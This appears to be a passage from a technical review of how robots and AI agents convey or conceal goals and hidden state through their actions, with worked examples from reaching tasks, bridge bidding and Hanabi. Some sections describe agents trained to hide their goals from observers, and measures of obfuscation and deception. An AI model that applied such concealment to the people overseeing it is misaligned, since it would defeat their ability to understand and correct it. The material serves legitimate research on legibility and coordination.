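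If the hand moves diagonally to the right at 45 degrees, it comes 8.4 cm closer to the right-hand object and 4.7 cm closer to the left-hand one. The score is 5 × (0.84 − 0.47), or about 1.9 nats, which means the move is more than six times as likely under the right-hand goal as under the left-hand one. An observer who started with no preference would now consider the right-hand goal 87% likely, compared with 66% after the direct move.

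The robot chooses the move with the highest value of λL + Q, where Q is the negative of the remaining distance to the object and λ sets how much clarity counts. The diagonal move leaves the hand 1.6 cm further from the object than the direct move does, so the robot chooses the diagonal move only when λ exceeds 0.13 in the units of this example.

L contains the same information as the observer's probability when there are two equally likely objects, but not when there are more, because L compares the true goal only with its strongest rival. If a move is twice as likely under the true goal as under a single rival, the observer's probability for the true goal is 67%. With nine such rivals it is only 18%, but L is 0.7 nats in both cases.

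### Belief in one goal and information about all of them

These scores have a simple link to information. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) defines the "information potential" of a robot's position as −log P(G*|x), where x is what the observer sees. This is the surprise that the observer would still feel on learning the true goal. Persiani and Hellström's tests use the same quantity under the name of cross-entropy, which compares the observer's belief with complete certainty about the true goal. Subtracting the remaining surprise from the initial surprise gives the information gained about that goal:

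log₂ [P(G*|x) / P(G*)]

The average of this over all goals and actions is Bob's gain from watching Alice, which equals the mutual information if his beliefs are correct. A legibility score usually doesn't average over goals, and the observer it models may be wrong about how the agent behaves. Either difference can change how we rate an agent.

Legibility can distinguish between two robots that have the same action information. If each robot in the reaching example uses the mirror image of its path when it wants the left-hand object, anyone who knows the robots' habits can tell either robot's goal from its first movement. Action information is therefore one bit for both. The assumed observer doesn't know these habits, and after 20 cm of forward movement it has gained 0.21 bits from the straight path and 0.62 bits from the wide one.

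The opposite error is also possible, because a movement that carries no information can get a high legibility score. Suppose a robot swings right whatever its goal, which leads the observer to give the right-hand object a probability of 77%. That is an excellent score if the right-hand object is the goal. When the left-hand object is the goal, the observer gives it a probability of only 23%, and the average gain over both goals is minus 0.25 bits. To use legibility as a measure of how informative an agent is, a researcher has to score the agent on every goal it might have.

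### When exaggeration stops helping

The legibility score does not penalise inefficient motion, because the cost of the path so far cancels out of the observer's belief. In the reaching example, if the hand has moved 20 cm forward and a metre to the right, far past the object, the observer's belief in the right-hand object is 97%. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, with two goals and a cost based on squared speed, more exaggeration always raises the score, so the highest-scoring path can be arbitrarily strange. A person watching might instead conclude that the robot is broken or is not reaching for either object.

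Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy was to limit the path's cost to C(ξ) ≤ β, a constraint they call a trust region. With a suitable limit, legibility improved for real viewers, but a very loose limit made them less confident about the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that the limit only keeps the robot away from paths where the observer model fails; it does not correct the model for those paths.

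Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, changed the setup so that the observer considers several models of the robot, each with its own goals and abilities, and also an "unknown" model, M⁰. M⁰ represents the possibility that the robot has malfunctioned or is doing something the observer hasn't thought of. It assigns every behaviour the same small probability, as if the robot acted at random, and the observer initially considers M⁰ less likely than the other models.

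This lets Sreedharan and colleagues define three properties with the same set of beliefs. Let τ be the behaviour seen so far.

- Explicability is the total probability of all the models other than M⁰ after the observer has seen τ. It is high if the observer can explain the behaviour somehow, even wrongly.
- Legibility is the total probability of those models, again without M⁰, that have the robot's true goal (or whatever else the robot wants to convey).
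- Predictability is the probability that the observer assigns to what the robot will in fact do next, given τ. Dragan and colleagues had instead defined it for a whole path and an observer who knows the goal.

Suppose an office robot may be fetching coffee or mail. The observer gives each a prior probability of 49.5% and gives M⁰ the remaining 1%. M⁰ assigns 1% to each of the hundred possible routes. The robot is fetching coffee and can take one of three routes.

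| Route | Probability if coffee | Probability if mail | Explicability | Legibility | Legibility without M⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both goals | 20% | 20% | over 99% | 50% | 50% |
| Mostly suits coffee | 20% | 2% | over 99% | 91% | 91% |
| Wild detour that rules out mail | 0.01% | 0% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

Without M⁰, the detour is the most legible route, because coffee is the only goal left. Adding M⁰ lets the observer conclude "neither", which makes the detour the least legible route. Legibility can never exceed explicability, because it sums the probabilities of only some of the models that explicability includes. Behaviour that nobody can explain is therefore also illegible, but it may still be predictable. If the robot cannot turn back and has only one way to continue, the observer can predict the rest of the route without understanding it.

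According to *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021), earlier researchers separated these properties through the assumptions they made. Those studying legibility gave M⁰ a probability of zero, and those studying explicability gave the observer only one model of the robot. The shared framework also covers agents that hide their goals. Sreedharan and colleagues measure obfuscation by the entropy of the observer's beliefs about the models, and deception by how little probability the observer gives the true model.

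In one of the team's online tests, 27 of 30 people who saw a robot take a detour of this kind said that it wanted neither coffee nor mail. They had heard that the robot might have other tasks, and the picture included a plant and a bin, so the test shows that people use the "neither" option when it is plausible. The test did not measure how readily they would think of this option unprompted, and the formula is sensitive to that. In the office example, lowering the prior probability of M⁰ from 1% to 0.1% raises the legibility of the detour from 33% to 83%.

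### What the observer expects and sees

Adding an unknown model does not settle what the observer considers efficient. People expect a point moving across a table to follow a straight line. For an arm with seven joints, Dragan and Srinivasa admit they don't know which movement people expect, and their earlier studies suggested that observers disagree. The researchers propose learning the cost function from a person's own demonstrations, or getting people used to how the robot moves.

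The observer may also know different facts than the robot does. Persiani and Hellström describe a rescue robot whose commander watches its position on a map. The robot has detected obstacles that the map does not show. A detour around one of them is efficient for the robot, but the commander may think the robot is heading for another room. The robot therefore has to use the commander's map to calculate how legible a route is, and its own map to calculate how efficient the route is. Persiani and Hellström call this second-order theory of mind, because the robot models what the commander believes about the robot.

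Goyal and colleagues also model inattention, by dividing the costs in the observer's calculation by a number λ (unrelated to the λ of Liu and colleagues). As λ grows, the observer's belief approaches an even spread over all the goals. In the reaching example, the path that swings right makes the true goal 77% likely when λ = 1, as in the table, but only 60% likely when λ = 3. An observer may also miss some moves. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), the best route for a legible agent changes when the observer sees each step only half the time.

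Even a good model of the observer's reasoning is of little use if it predicts what they will infer about something they don't need to know. A pedestrian who meets a robot in a corridor can guess that it is going to the other end, but needs to know which side it will pass on. Goyal and colleagues found that people rated a robot that signalled its destination as less competent than one that signalled a passing side and adapted that choice to them.

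Another risk arises when the hidden state is the robot's own belief, because Liu and colleagues' score rises as the robot makes that belief clearer, whether or not it is correct. Clear motion towards the wrong object might help the person notice the mistake early, but a confident robot also takes more control of the arm, which could make the mistake harder to correct. Liu and colleagues did not test this case, and their experiments used only two objects.

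### Several observers

A robot in a warehouse or a restaurant may have many people watching it, each from a different place. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) assign each observer a region they can see and a motive between −1 and 1. The robot should be clear to friendly observers, who have positive motives, and unclear to hostile ones, who have negative motives. The score adds up legibility for the friendly observers and illegibility, defined as one minus legibility, for the hostile ones, weighting each by the strength of the observer's motive. For each observer, it counts only the part of the path they can see.

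A path that is ideal for an observer who sees everything can fail for one with a limited view. In one simulated scene, the most legible path curved away from the other goals, which took it out of the only observer's field of view. It scored 0.333 for that observer, compared with 0.440 for a straight line and 0.452 for a path designed for what the observer could see. The improvement over the straight line was small because staying in view meant moving towards the wrong goals.

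A robot can easily show its goal to a friendly observer and hide it from a hostile one if it can stay out of the hostile observer's sight. In a scene where the two observers' views overlapped, one path passed through the friendly observer's region and avoided the hostile observer's entirely. It raised legibility for the friendly observer to 0.540, from 0.438 on the straight-line path. The model assumes that an unseen robot reveals nothing, which is optimistic because an observer who knows the building could learn something from not seeing the robot pass.

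When one observer's region lay entirely inside the other's, the robot could not separate them. Both observers in the model reason the same way, so any movement they both see affects them alike. Even when the hostile observer had only a quarter of the friendly one's weight, the program's path reduced legibility for the friendly observer from 0.431 to 0.390.

The program's paths also became more extreme the longer it ran, much as those from Dragan and Srinivasa's formula had. Its observers also never learn, but Yammanuru and colleagues note that an observer who sees the same deceptive movement several times may come to recognise it, and a score based on a fixed observer would not reflect this.

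## Simulations: agents trained to reveal or hide what they know

Legibility scores assume an observer who always reasons the same way. In a simulation, researchers can replace this observer with a second algorithm that learns from experience what the first agent's actions mean. In 2018 Strouse and colleagues did this with action information, the mutual information between an agent's action and its goal in a given state.

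### A bonus for information

Alice, who knows the goal, trains alone. She never meets Bob and has no model of him. Her training maximises

J = E[r] + β I(A;G|S)

where E[r] is her expected reward from the task. If β is positive, she gains by revealing her goal, and if it is negative, she gains by hiding it. The size of β determines how much of the task reward she will give up to do so.

Each round of training starts with a random goal, which Alice pursues with her current policy. At every step, the program computes the KL divergence between her policy for this goal and her base policy, which is the mixture of her policies for all the goals. It multiplies the divergence by β and adds the result to her reward for that step. The program then changes her policy in two ways:

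- It makes actions more likely if they led to a higher total than expected, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The total includes the bonuses from later steps, so Alice learns to go where she will be able to reveal or hide her goal.
- It adjusts her action probabilities in the current state directly. A positive β pushes her policies for the different goals apart, and a negative β pulls them together.

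Strouse and colleagues first tried this in the five-by-five grid with a goal in each top corner, setting β to 0.025 or −0.025. A step that fully reveals the goal changes Alice's reward by only about 0.02 points, while reaching the correct corner earns one point. This small change is enough to affect her behaviour because she can reveal or hide her goal in this grid without taking a longer route. When β was positive, she moved towards the correct side from her first step, and when it was negative, she went up as far as she could before turning.

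The researchers then froze Alice's policy and trained Bob, a neural network with a memory, who saw her moves and his own position but not the goal. They trained five Alices for each setting of β, including zero, and ten Bobs for each Alice, and reported the best Bob's results. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice had learned to hide it than when she had learned to reveal it.

Results for an Alice with no bonus fell in between, but closer to those for the Alice who revealed her goal, so most of the 30% came from hiding. Reporting the best of ten Bobs is a reasonable way to estimate what a capable partner or opponent could learn, but it is a poor guide to what a typical one would learn. Bob's performance also varied much more across Alices when they hid their goals.

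In a second game, Alice and Bob each had to fetch a key before entering one of two doors, and each could carry only the first key they reached. Most keys opened only one door, so Alice revealed the goal if she picked one up. She could hide it by fetching a master key that opened both doors, but this took longer. Bob started closer to the doors and could beat her if he learned the goal early.

With β at −0.25, Alice learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. When Bob trained with Alices that had this penalty, he arrived first or tied much less than half the time. He nearly always did so when Alice had no penalty and took the shortest route. The penalty could therefore teach her a strategy that did worse in solo training but better against an opponent she had never met. A positive β made no visible difference, because the shortest route already revealed the goal. The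 game is good evidence that this kind of training can teach an agent to hide information even when doing so makes it perform worse alone, but it doesn't test whether accepting worse solo performance to reveal more would help a partner.

### Rewarding the partner's correct belief

Action information rewards Alice for behaving differently under different goals, even if her partner cannot tell what the differences mean. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, reward an agent for improving its partner's belief instead. Let x be the agent's hidden state, such as its hand of cards, and let b(x) be the probability that the partner's belief assigns to it. The bonus for an action is

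r_c = ln b_new(x) − ln b_best(x)

where b_new is the partner's belief after the action and b_best is the most accurate belief the partner has held so far. An action that raises the probability of the truth from 25% to 50%, for example, earns 0.69 nats. Because the comparison is with the best earlier belief, an agent cannot collect the bonus repeatedly by misleading its partner and then correcting the mistake.

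The method, called policy belief learning, trains two networks in turn. A belief network learns from records of play to predict a player's hidden state from its actions. A policy network then learns to maximise the task reward plus α times r_c while the belief network is held fixed. Actions mean something different under the new policy, so the belief network has to be retrained.

Tian and colleagues tested the method on bidding in bridge. Each partner sees only their own 13 cards, and they take turns naming contracts, which specify how many tricks they will try to win and which suit will be trumps. The final contract stands. A bid gives the partner information, but it also rules out all lower contracts, because each contract must be higher than the last. The opponents always passed, which made the task much simpler than real bridge.

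The researchers compared the agents on 30,000 new deals, averaging over six training runs. Agents with the bonus learned more slowly at first but ended with higher scores than agents trained without it. Both groups had the same networks and training schedule, so the result is better evidence for the bonus than a comparison with a different kind of agent would be. All the agents started from a policy that averaged 0.038 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Agents that remembered only the latest bid reached an average of 0.065, and agents that remembered every bid did better.

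The beliefs were accurate on average. Bridge players often value a hand by counting 4 points for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack, so an average hand has 10 points, or 2.5 per suit. The table compares the points opening bidders held with the points their partners then believed they held.

| Opening bid | Points in the named suit | Partner's belief | Points in the whole hand | Partner's belief |
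|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | – | – | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| One club | 4.8 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| One heart | 4.7 | 4.7 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| One spade | 4.5 | 4.6 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Four clubs | 6.6 | 6.2 | 16.5 | 16.0 |

The largest error in a single suit came after an opening bid of four clubs, when bidders held 5.3 points in diamonds on average and their partners estimated 4.0. Averages can hide errors about individual hands, but these show that the partners had learned what each bid usually meant. A person might guess some of these meanings, since naming a suit showed strength in it and passing showed a weak hand, but the researchers did not test whether people could.

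In bridge, both partners used the same belief network. Tian and colleagues gave the partners separate belief networks in a game where one agent, Guide, knows which of three landmarks the other, Listener, has to reach. Guide cannot send messages, and it estimates Listener's belief with a network trained on different data from Listener's. With the bonus, Guide learned to walk to the correct landmark and Listener learned to follow. Without it, Listener learned to ignore Guide and stand in the middle of the three landmarks.

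### The Bayesian Action Decoder

An agent can also learn to communicate without any bonus for conveying information. In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) rewarded their Hanabi agents only for the score but gave them a way to decode each other's actions.

Both players keep the same "public belief" about the hidden cards, based only on what both can see. Before each turn, the program chooses a plan that assigns an action to every hand the partner might hold. The acting player sees the partner's actual hand and takes the action assigned to it. The partner also knows the plan, and can rule out every hand with a different assigned action. For example, if the plan is to hint "red" only when the partner's newest card is playable, a red hint rules out all the hands in which that card isn't playable.

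This also solves a problem with learning to communicate by trial and error. An agent has to vary its actions to discover good ones, but if it varies them for the same hand, its partner cannot tell what they mean. The Bayesian Action Decoder instead varies its plans, each of which specifies exactly one action for each hand.

Foerster and colleagues measured how much the agents learned beyond the literal hints. They compared the agents' true cards with the agents' beliefs about them, and with beliefs based only on the hints and a count of the visible cards. They concluded that the agents obtained roughly 40% of their information through conventions.

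The paper also describes this result as a 40% reduction in uncertainty compared with the literal beliefs, but that is a different quantity. Suppose a card starts with 4.5 bits of uncertainty, literal information reduces this to 2 bits, and conventions reduce it further to 1.2 bits. Conventions then remove 40% of the remaining uncertainty but supply only 24% of the total information gained. By either measure, the agents learned a substantial amount from the choice of action.

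One clear convention in the records was that when an agent hinted "red" or "yellow", its partner next played its newest card more than 80% of the time. Agents also sometimes signaled to their partner by playing a card they knew would fail.

The agents averaged 24.17 points over 100,000 games and scored perfectly in 58.6% of them. The best comparison agents, which received only the literal beliefs, averaged 23.92 and scored perfectly in 47.5%. The difference measures the benefit of explicitly calculating what an action implies. It doesn't measure the value of conventions, because the comparison agents could develop their own.

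The calculation works only if the partner knows the plan. The agents chose plans with the same network and a random seed shared before the game, so each could work out exactly what the other would have done with a different hand. A human partner would have neither the network nor the seed.

### A robot that watches a learner

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) reverses the roles, so that the person has the information and the robot has to infer it. A multi-armed bandit is a set of slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts. In each round, the person suggests an arm and the robot decides which arm to pull. Only the person sees the payout, so the robot has to learn which arm is best from the person's suggestions. The "people" in the study were all simulated strategies.

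The paper proves that a robot cannot do well unless the suggestions are informative. If there are N arms and the robot chooses a wrong one in round t with probability at most f(t), then the suggestions up to that round must carry at least

(1 − f(t)) log₂ N − 1

bits about which arm is best. The proof applies Fano's inequality and then simplifies it. With four arms and a 10% error rate, the simplified formula requires at least 0.8 bits. Fano's inequality itself requires 1.37 bits if each arm is equally likely to be the best. With only two arms, the simplified formula never requires any information.

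A person who chooses badly alone may still be an excellent partner for a robot. In one simple strategy, the person suggests the same arm again if it has just paid out, and otherwise suggests a different arm at random. Somebody who plays this way alone never settles on the best arm. But if payouts are all or nothing, a robot that understands the strategy can infer from each suggestion whether the last pull paid out, and so can choose as well as if it had seen the payouts itself.

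Chan and colleagues tested this in games with four arms and 50 rounds. They measured regret, the expected payout lost by not always pulling the best arm. With a robot's help, the simple strategy had a regret of 3.5, nearly as good as the 3.2 of the best strategy for playing alone.

Across about a dozen simulated strategies, those whose first five suggestions carried more information about the best arm had lower regret when assisted, with a correlation of −0.82. More deterministic learners were also easier to help. Random suggestions make it harder for the robot to tell which suggestions reflect the payouts. But consistency alone is not enough, since a learner who always suggests the same arm tells the robot nothing about the payouts.

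This correlation is some of the most direct simulated evidence that mutual information predicts how well a team does. But many of the strategies were variants of the same two learning rules, so they were not a dozen independent cases. The researchers had also trained a separate robot for each strategy, so every robot had learned how to interpret its partner.

A robot trained for the wrong strategy could lower its partner's score. The simple strategy gained 3.75 points with a robot trained for it, but lost 1.97 points with one trained for a person who already knows the best arm and occasionally makes mistakes. Some robots worked better with unfamiliar partners. One trained with a learner who usually suggests the best arm so far, and occasionally a random one, also helped three other kinds of learner.

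The benefit of informative choices also depended on how much payout they gave up. In a version where the person and the robot took turns pulling arms, the person's choices affected the payout directly, and the simple strategy was less useful. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a related game in which the person acts first and the robot updates its beliefs before responding. The person then has a reason to consider both an action's direct effect and what the robot will infer from it.

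### Training with a specific observer

More recent methods often include a particular observer in training. In *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026) simulated an aircraft that had to stay near a target. An observer estimated the aircraft's position and velocity from its steering commands alone, using a standard tracking algorithm and full knowledge of the aircraft's policy. The researchers ran this algorithm during training and gave the aircraft extra reward when the estimate was accurate.

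An aircraft trained only to stay near the target tended to circle it. On a perfect circle around the target, the steering command is the same at every point, so an observer cannot use it to tell where on the circle the aircraft is. In an example flight, the aircraft trained with the extra reward flew a similar circle, shifted slightly to one side of the target. Over 14,500 simulated flights, the observer's final estimate was within 10 metres about 90% of the time with the extra reward, compared with 60% for the ordinary policy. Reward on the main task fell by about 1% in a typical comparison.

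Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied messages rather than actions. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, they trained language models to choose the best of four options when each model knew only some of the options' ratings. They rewarded each message according to how much it raised the probability that the sender's teammates should assign to the correct option. A message that raises this probability from one in four to one in two for each of two teammates is worth two bits.

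This is essentially Tian and colleagues' bonus, added up over the teammates, but the program calculates the beliefs differently. Tian and colleagues used a network that learned whatever code the agents had developed, while Chen and colleagues used an exact calculation that interprets each reported rating literally, so a private code would get no reward. Chen and colleagues also withheld the reward from false or unsupported statements, even if these happened to point to the right option.

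On seven new collaborative tasks, the trained models beat models that had learned only from the team's final result. For each of the three models tested, the total advantage was 21 to 25 points out of a possible 700. The trained models shared more of their private information in several tasks, but they did no better on a broader check for withheld information. The results suggest that the benefits of rewarding literal information can carry over to new tasks. However, these models sent messages in ordinary language, which they already understood, while an agent that can communicate only through its moves has no such language to start from.

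Researchers can instead train the observer. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) gives an agent a separate module that learns to predict its partner's location and next actions from what the agent has seen so far. The training gives extra weight to moments when the partner is out of sight.

### Partners who have not trained together

In the experiments with Alice and Bob, bridge, Hanabi and the aircraft, the observer either practised with the agent or knew its policy from the start. The results show that training can make an agent's actions carry information that such an observer can use, but not that an untrained person could use it. Tian and colleagues leave the study of partners who form beliefs in different ways to future research.

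Tests between separately trained agents suggest this is a serious limitation. Chirra and colleagues compared several methods on Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. In one kitchen, where partners have to settle on a convention as they play, agents from ordinary self-play averaged 145 points with their usual partners and −81 with agents from other training runs. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 and 172, respectively. The model received no bonus for information, only instructions to write programs that would work with unfamiliar partners.

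Agents from different runs can therefore understand each other without having practised together, but they do not necessarily communicate as people do. Fukushima and Puphal found that experienced Hanabi players sometimes hint at one card to tell their partner to play a different one. None of the agents trained by off-belief learning learned to use such hints.

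## Games between AI agents: entropy, coordination and context measures

AI agents can easily play thousands of games with each other, and a program can record every move. From these records, researchers can calculate how varied an agent's actions are and how closely one player's moves follow the other's, without knowing how the agents were built. Siu and colleagues did this for Hanabi in 2025 to find out whether statistics from games without people could predict how people would rate an agent as a teammate. They used four measures based on information theory: the entropy of an agent's actions, the entropy of pairs of consecutive actions, instantaneous coordination and context independence.

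### Counting actions

In two-player Hanabi there are 20 possible actions: playing or discarding any of five cards, and naming any of five colours or five ranks. Action-distribution entropy is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

where p(a) is the share of the agent's moves in which it takes action a. The maximum is ln 20, or 3.00 nats, for an agent that uses all 20 actions equally often. An agent that always discards its oldest card has an entropy of zero. If it does so half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the ten hints, its entropy is 1.84 nats.

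Action-response entropy applies the same formula to pairs, each consisting of one player's move and the other player's next move. There are 20 × 20 = 400 possible pairs, so the maximum is 5.99 nats. Instantaneous coordination (IC) is the mutual information between the two moves in a pair:

IC = I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B)

where A is the first player's move, B is the reply and H(A,B) is the entropy of the pairs. If both players keep the same individual habits, a higher pair entropy therefore means less coordination.

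Suppose Alice hints "red" half the time and "blue" the other half, and Bob then either plays his newest card or discards his oldest. Bob's newest card is playable half the time. The table compares three pairs of players, with values in nats.

| Behaviour | Alice's entropy | Pair entropy | IC | Information in Alice's hint about the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice hints "red" if the card is playable; Bob plays after "red" and discards after "blue" | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
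| Alice hints at random; Bob plays after "red" and discards after "blue" | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Alice hints "red" if the card is playable; Bob plays or discards at random | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.69 |

The first two pairs have the same values for all three measures, although Alice's hints reveal whether the card is playable in one pair and nothing in the other. The two entropies and IC describe only habits of play because their calculation uses no hidden state. A full record of a game includes the hidden cards, so a researcher could also calculate the last column, a simple form of action information that is not in Siu and colleagues' list of measures.

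### Coordination between one move and the next

IC comes from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for influencing each other. The agents gathered apples on a map, and each could see only its surroundings. To calculate agent A's influence on agent B, the researchers compared B's action probabilities after A's actual move with their average over the moves A might have made instead. The reward was the KL divergence between these two distributions, and its average is the mutual information between the agents' actions in a given state.

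One agent trained with this reward learned to move only when it was going after an apple. An agent that saw it move could infer that there was an apple outside its view. The first agent's movements therefore carried information about a hidden state, although the reward formula had no term for apples.

Jaques and colleagues also gave agents a separate message channel and used IC to measure how much a listener's next action depended on the message. Agents without the influence reward showed almost no coordination, while agents with it showed a lot, but only when their influence was at least average. Influence was above average in fewer than 10% of time steps, so an average over whole games can hide the few signals that matter. IC also misses delayed effects, such as a hint about a card that the partner plays three turns later.

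In the same experiments, agents that were influenced more by messages tended to earn more reward. Across 100 training set-ups, the correlation was 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. This is evidence that listening helped the agents, but measuring influence requires calculating what an agent would have done after a different message, while IC can be calculated from the record of what happened.

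Lowe and colleagues described a case in which IC is zero even though a listener uses every message. One agent always announces its next action truthfully, and the other chooses the best reply. The payoffs change at random each round, so the best reply to a given announcement changes too. Over many rounds, each announcement precedes each reply equally often, so the average shows no dependence between them. Similarly, a Hanabi hint may mean "play this" in one situation and "keep this" in another.

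In Hanabi, IC can be positive even when no agent is listening. Lowe and colleagues could treat a positive IC as sufficient evidence of listening because the messages in their games used no resources and had no effect except through the other agent. Bard and colleagues point out that Hanabi has no separate channel for such messages. If Alice uses the last hint token, Bob cannot give a hint on his next turn, whether or not he understood hers, so some of the dependence between consecutive moves comes from the rules of the game.

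### Signals that nobody uses

Lowe and colleagues found signalling without listening in an experiment where two agents exchanged messages before choosing actions in games with random payoffs. They measured speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. They then trained new agents the same way, but replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it, so the messages could not serve any purpose.

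Speaker consistency hardly changed. In games with two actions per player, it was 0.20 with or without the replacement. With four actions, it was 0.51 with real messages and 0.49 with replaced ones. With eight actions, it was 0.54 and 0.60. An agent's messages and actions were related because the same layers of its network produced both. When the researchers used separate networks, the values fell to 0.03, 0.12 and 0.02.

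Context independence and entropy were also misleading. In the smallest games, context independence was 0.41 for the trained agents and 0.14 for agents that sent random messages. Message entropy was 1.12 nats for the trained agents and 1.39 nats for random messages. Both differences looked like signs of communication. Lowe and colleagues concluded that message entropy indicates neither signalling nor listening, since an agent that always sends the same message also has low entropy.

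A direct test for listening is to change the message in a given situation and calculate how the receiver's action probabilities change. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, changing the message made practically no difference. The messages were also redundant, since a separate program could predict an agent's action from the payoffs about as well without the message as with it.

Siu and colleagues considered measures of this kind but left them out because using them would have required modifying the Hanabi software. Their four measures can therefore show that two agents' moves are statistically related, but not that one agent is responding to what the other meant.

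### Context independence

Calculating context independence (CI) requires more than a list of moves. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018) proposed the measure in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* for a game in which a speaker gives a listener instructions, using a code that the two develop during training. In the instruction to collect two yellow blocks, for example, "two" and "yellow" are concepts, which the speaker has a small set of symbols to express.

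For each concept c, let m_c be the symbol that most strongly indicates it, meaning the symbol m with the highest p(c|m). Then

CI = (1/N) Σ p(m_c|c) p(c|m_c)

where the sum runs over all N concepts. The first factor is how often the speaker uses the symbol when the concept applies, and the second is how often the concept applies when the speaker uses the symbol. A code with exactly one symbol for each concept, and no other uses for that symbol, scores 1.

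Suppose the only concepts are "red" and "blue", and they are equally common. If the speaker has two interchangeable symbols for each colour, each concept contributes ½ × 1, so CI is 0.5. If the speaker uses a single symbol for both colours, each concept contributes 1 × ½, and CI is again 0.5. But a listener who knows the code always learns the colour in the first case and learns nothing about it in the second. CI therefore measures how close a code is to having one symbol per concept, not how much information it carries.

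Bogin and colleagues' results illustrate how a code can be perfectly clear to someone who knows it and still be hard for a newcomer to learn. They tested a speaker that used a fixed but arbitrary string of symbols for each task. With eight colours and three numbers, listeners learned the code and completed nearly every task, although such codes scored only 0.09 to 0.17 on CI. When the game also included different kinds of mission, listeners could no longer learn the arbitrary code well and succeeded only 22% to 35% of the time, compared with 85% to 95% with speakers trained by Bogin and colleagues' own method.

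Hanabi has no ready-made list of concepts, so Siu and colleagues built one from basic facts, such as how many hint tokens remain, what colour a card is and whether somebody has just hinted at it. They combined these facts with "and", "or" and "not", and sampled 500 of the resulting logical formulas. One formula might be "the card is red and a player has just hinted at it". Each formula counts as a concept, and the actions an agent takes while the formula is true count as the messages for that concept. CI can therefore reflect hidden state, since some formulas may mention a hidden card, but it averages these with formulas about facts that both players can see.

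Siu and colleagues also reversed the interpretation, treating a low score as good. Bogin and colleagues' game usually had more symbols than concepts, but Hanabi has far more situations worth describing than actions, so players can communicate a lot only if the same action means different things in different situations. For example, a hint that points out a 1 may mean "play it" at the start of the game and "discard it" once every stack has been started.

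A simulation in *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* (Główka, 2023) provides some support for this argument. Pressure to keep the vocabulary small was enough to produce signals that were ambiguous out of context but allowed nearly perfect communication in context.

An agent can also get a low score by ignoring the situation. If its actions do not depend on whether c is true, then p(m_c|c) equals p(m_c) and p(c|m_c) equals p(c), so each concept contributes p(m_c) × p(c). For example, if such an agent uses four kinds of action equally often and the formulas are true 40% of the time, its CI is 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. An agent with subtle conventions and an agent with none may therefore both have low scores, and the scores also depend on how often the sampled formulas are true in each agent's games.

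### The values for eight agents

Siu and colleagues collected rule-based, search-based and learning agents and had each pair play 125 games. They chose eight agents for later games with people. RandomBot picks any legal move. HolmesBot follows rules for hinting at playable and valuable cards, and draws inferences about its own hand. SmartBot, also rule-based, uses common human conventions. Other-Play and Any-Play are learning methods designed to train agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and the versions here also learned to predict whether their cards were playable. The other three agents were trained with off-belief learning, at levels 1, 2 and 4.

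The table gives the average values. The second column of scores is for games with agents built by other methods.

| Agent | Self-play score | Score with other agents | Action entropy | Pair entropy | IC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomBot | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.91 | 4.11 | 0.02 | 0.101 |
| HolmesBot | 20.7 | 6.2 | 2.56 | 4.27 | 0.45 | 0.118 |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | 10.4 | 2.73 | 4.64 | 0.37 | 0.105 |
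| Other-Play | 23.9 | 16.4 | 2.74 | 4.69 | 0.36 | 0.105 |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 16.1 | 2.65 | 4.58 | 0.44 | 0.107 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 12.5 | 2.76 | 4.76 | 0.16 | 0.103 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 14.8 | 2.82 | 4.74 | 0.27 | 0.104 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 13.5 | 2.80 | 4.73 | 0.33 | 0.103 |

Among the off-belief agents, IC rises with each level, from 0.16 to 0.27 to 0.33. Action entropy and CI hardly change, and neither rises or falls consistently with level. Pair entropy falls slightly, but by much less than its spread within each level. Within this family, IC seems to reflect how much the agents rely on the meaning of each other's moves.

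IC is less useful for comparing different kinds of agent. HolmesBot and Any-Play have almost the same IC, 0.45 and 0.44, but average 6.2 and 16.1 points respectively with other agents. A simple habit, such as always playing a card as soon as the partner hints at it, can produce a high IC whether or not the card fits.

RandomBot shows how action entropy can mislead as a measure of communication. Its entropy is 2.912 nats, close to the maximum of 3.00 and equivalent to choosing evenly among about 18 actions. The other seven agents range from 2.56 to 2.82 nats, equivalent to 13 to 17 actions. Ranking the agents' communication by entropy would therefore put RandomBot first.

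RandomBot also has the lowest pair entropy of the eight, even though it acts at random. Siu and colleagues explain that it loses its lives quickly. Its partners therefore make mostly early-game moves, typically hints, when there are fewer sensible options. RandomBot's pair entropy minus its action entropy roughly measures how varied the other player's moves are. The difference is about 1.2 nats, equivalent to three equally likely actions. For level 4 of off-belief learning, it is 1.9 nats, or about seven actions.

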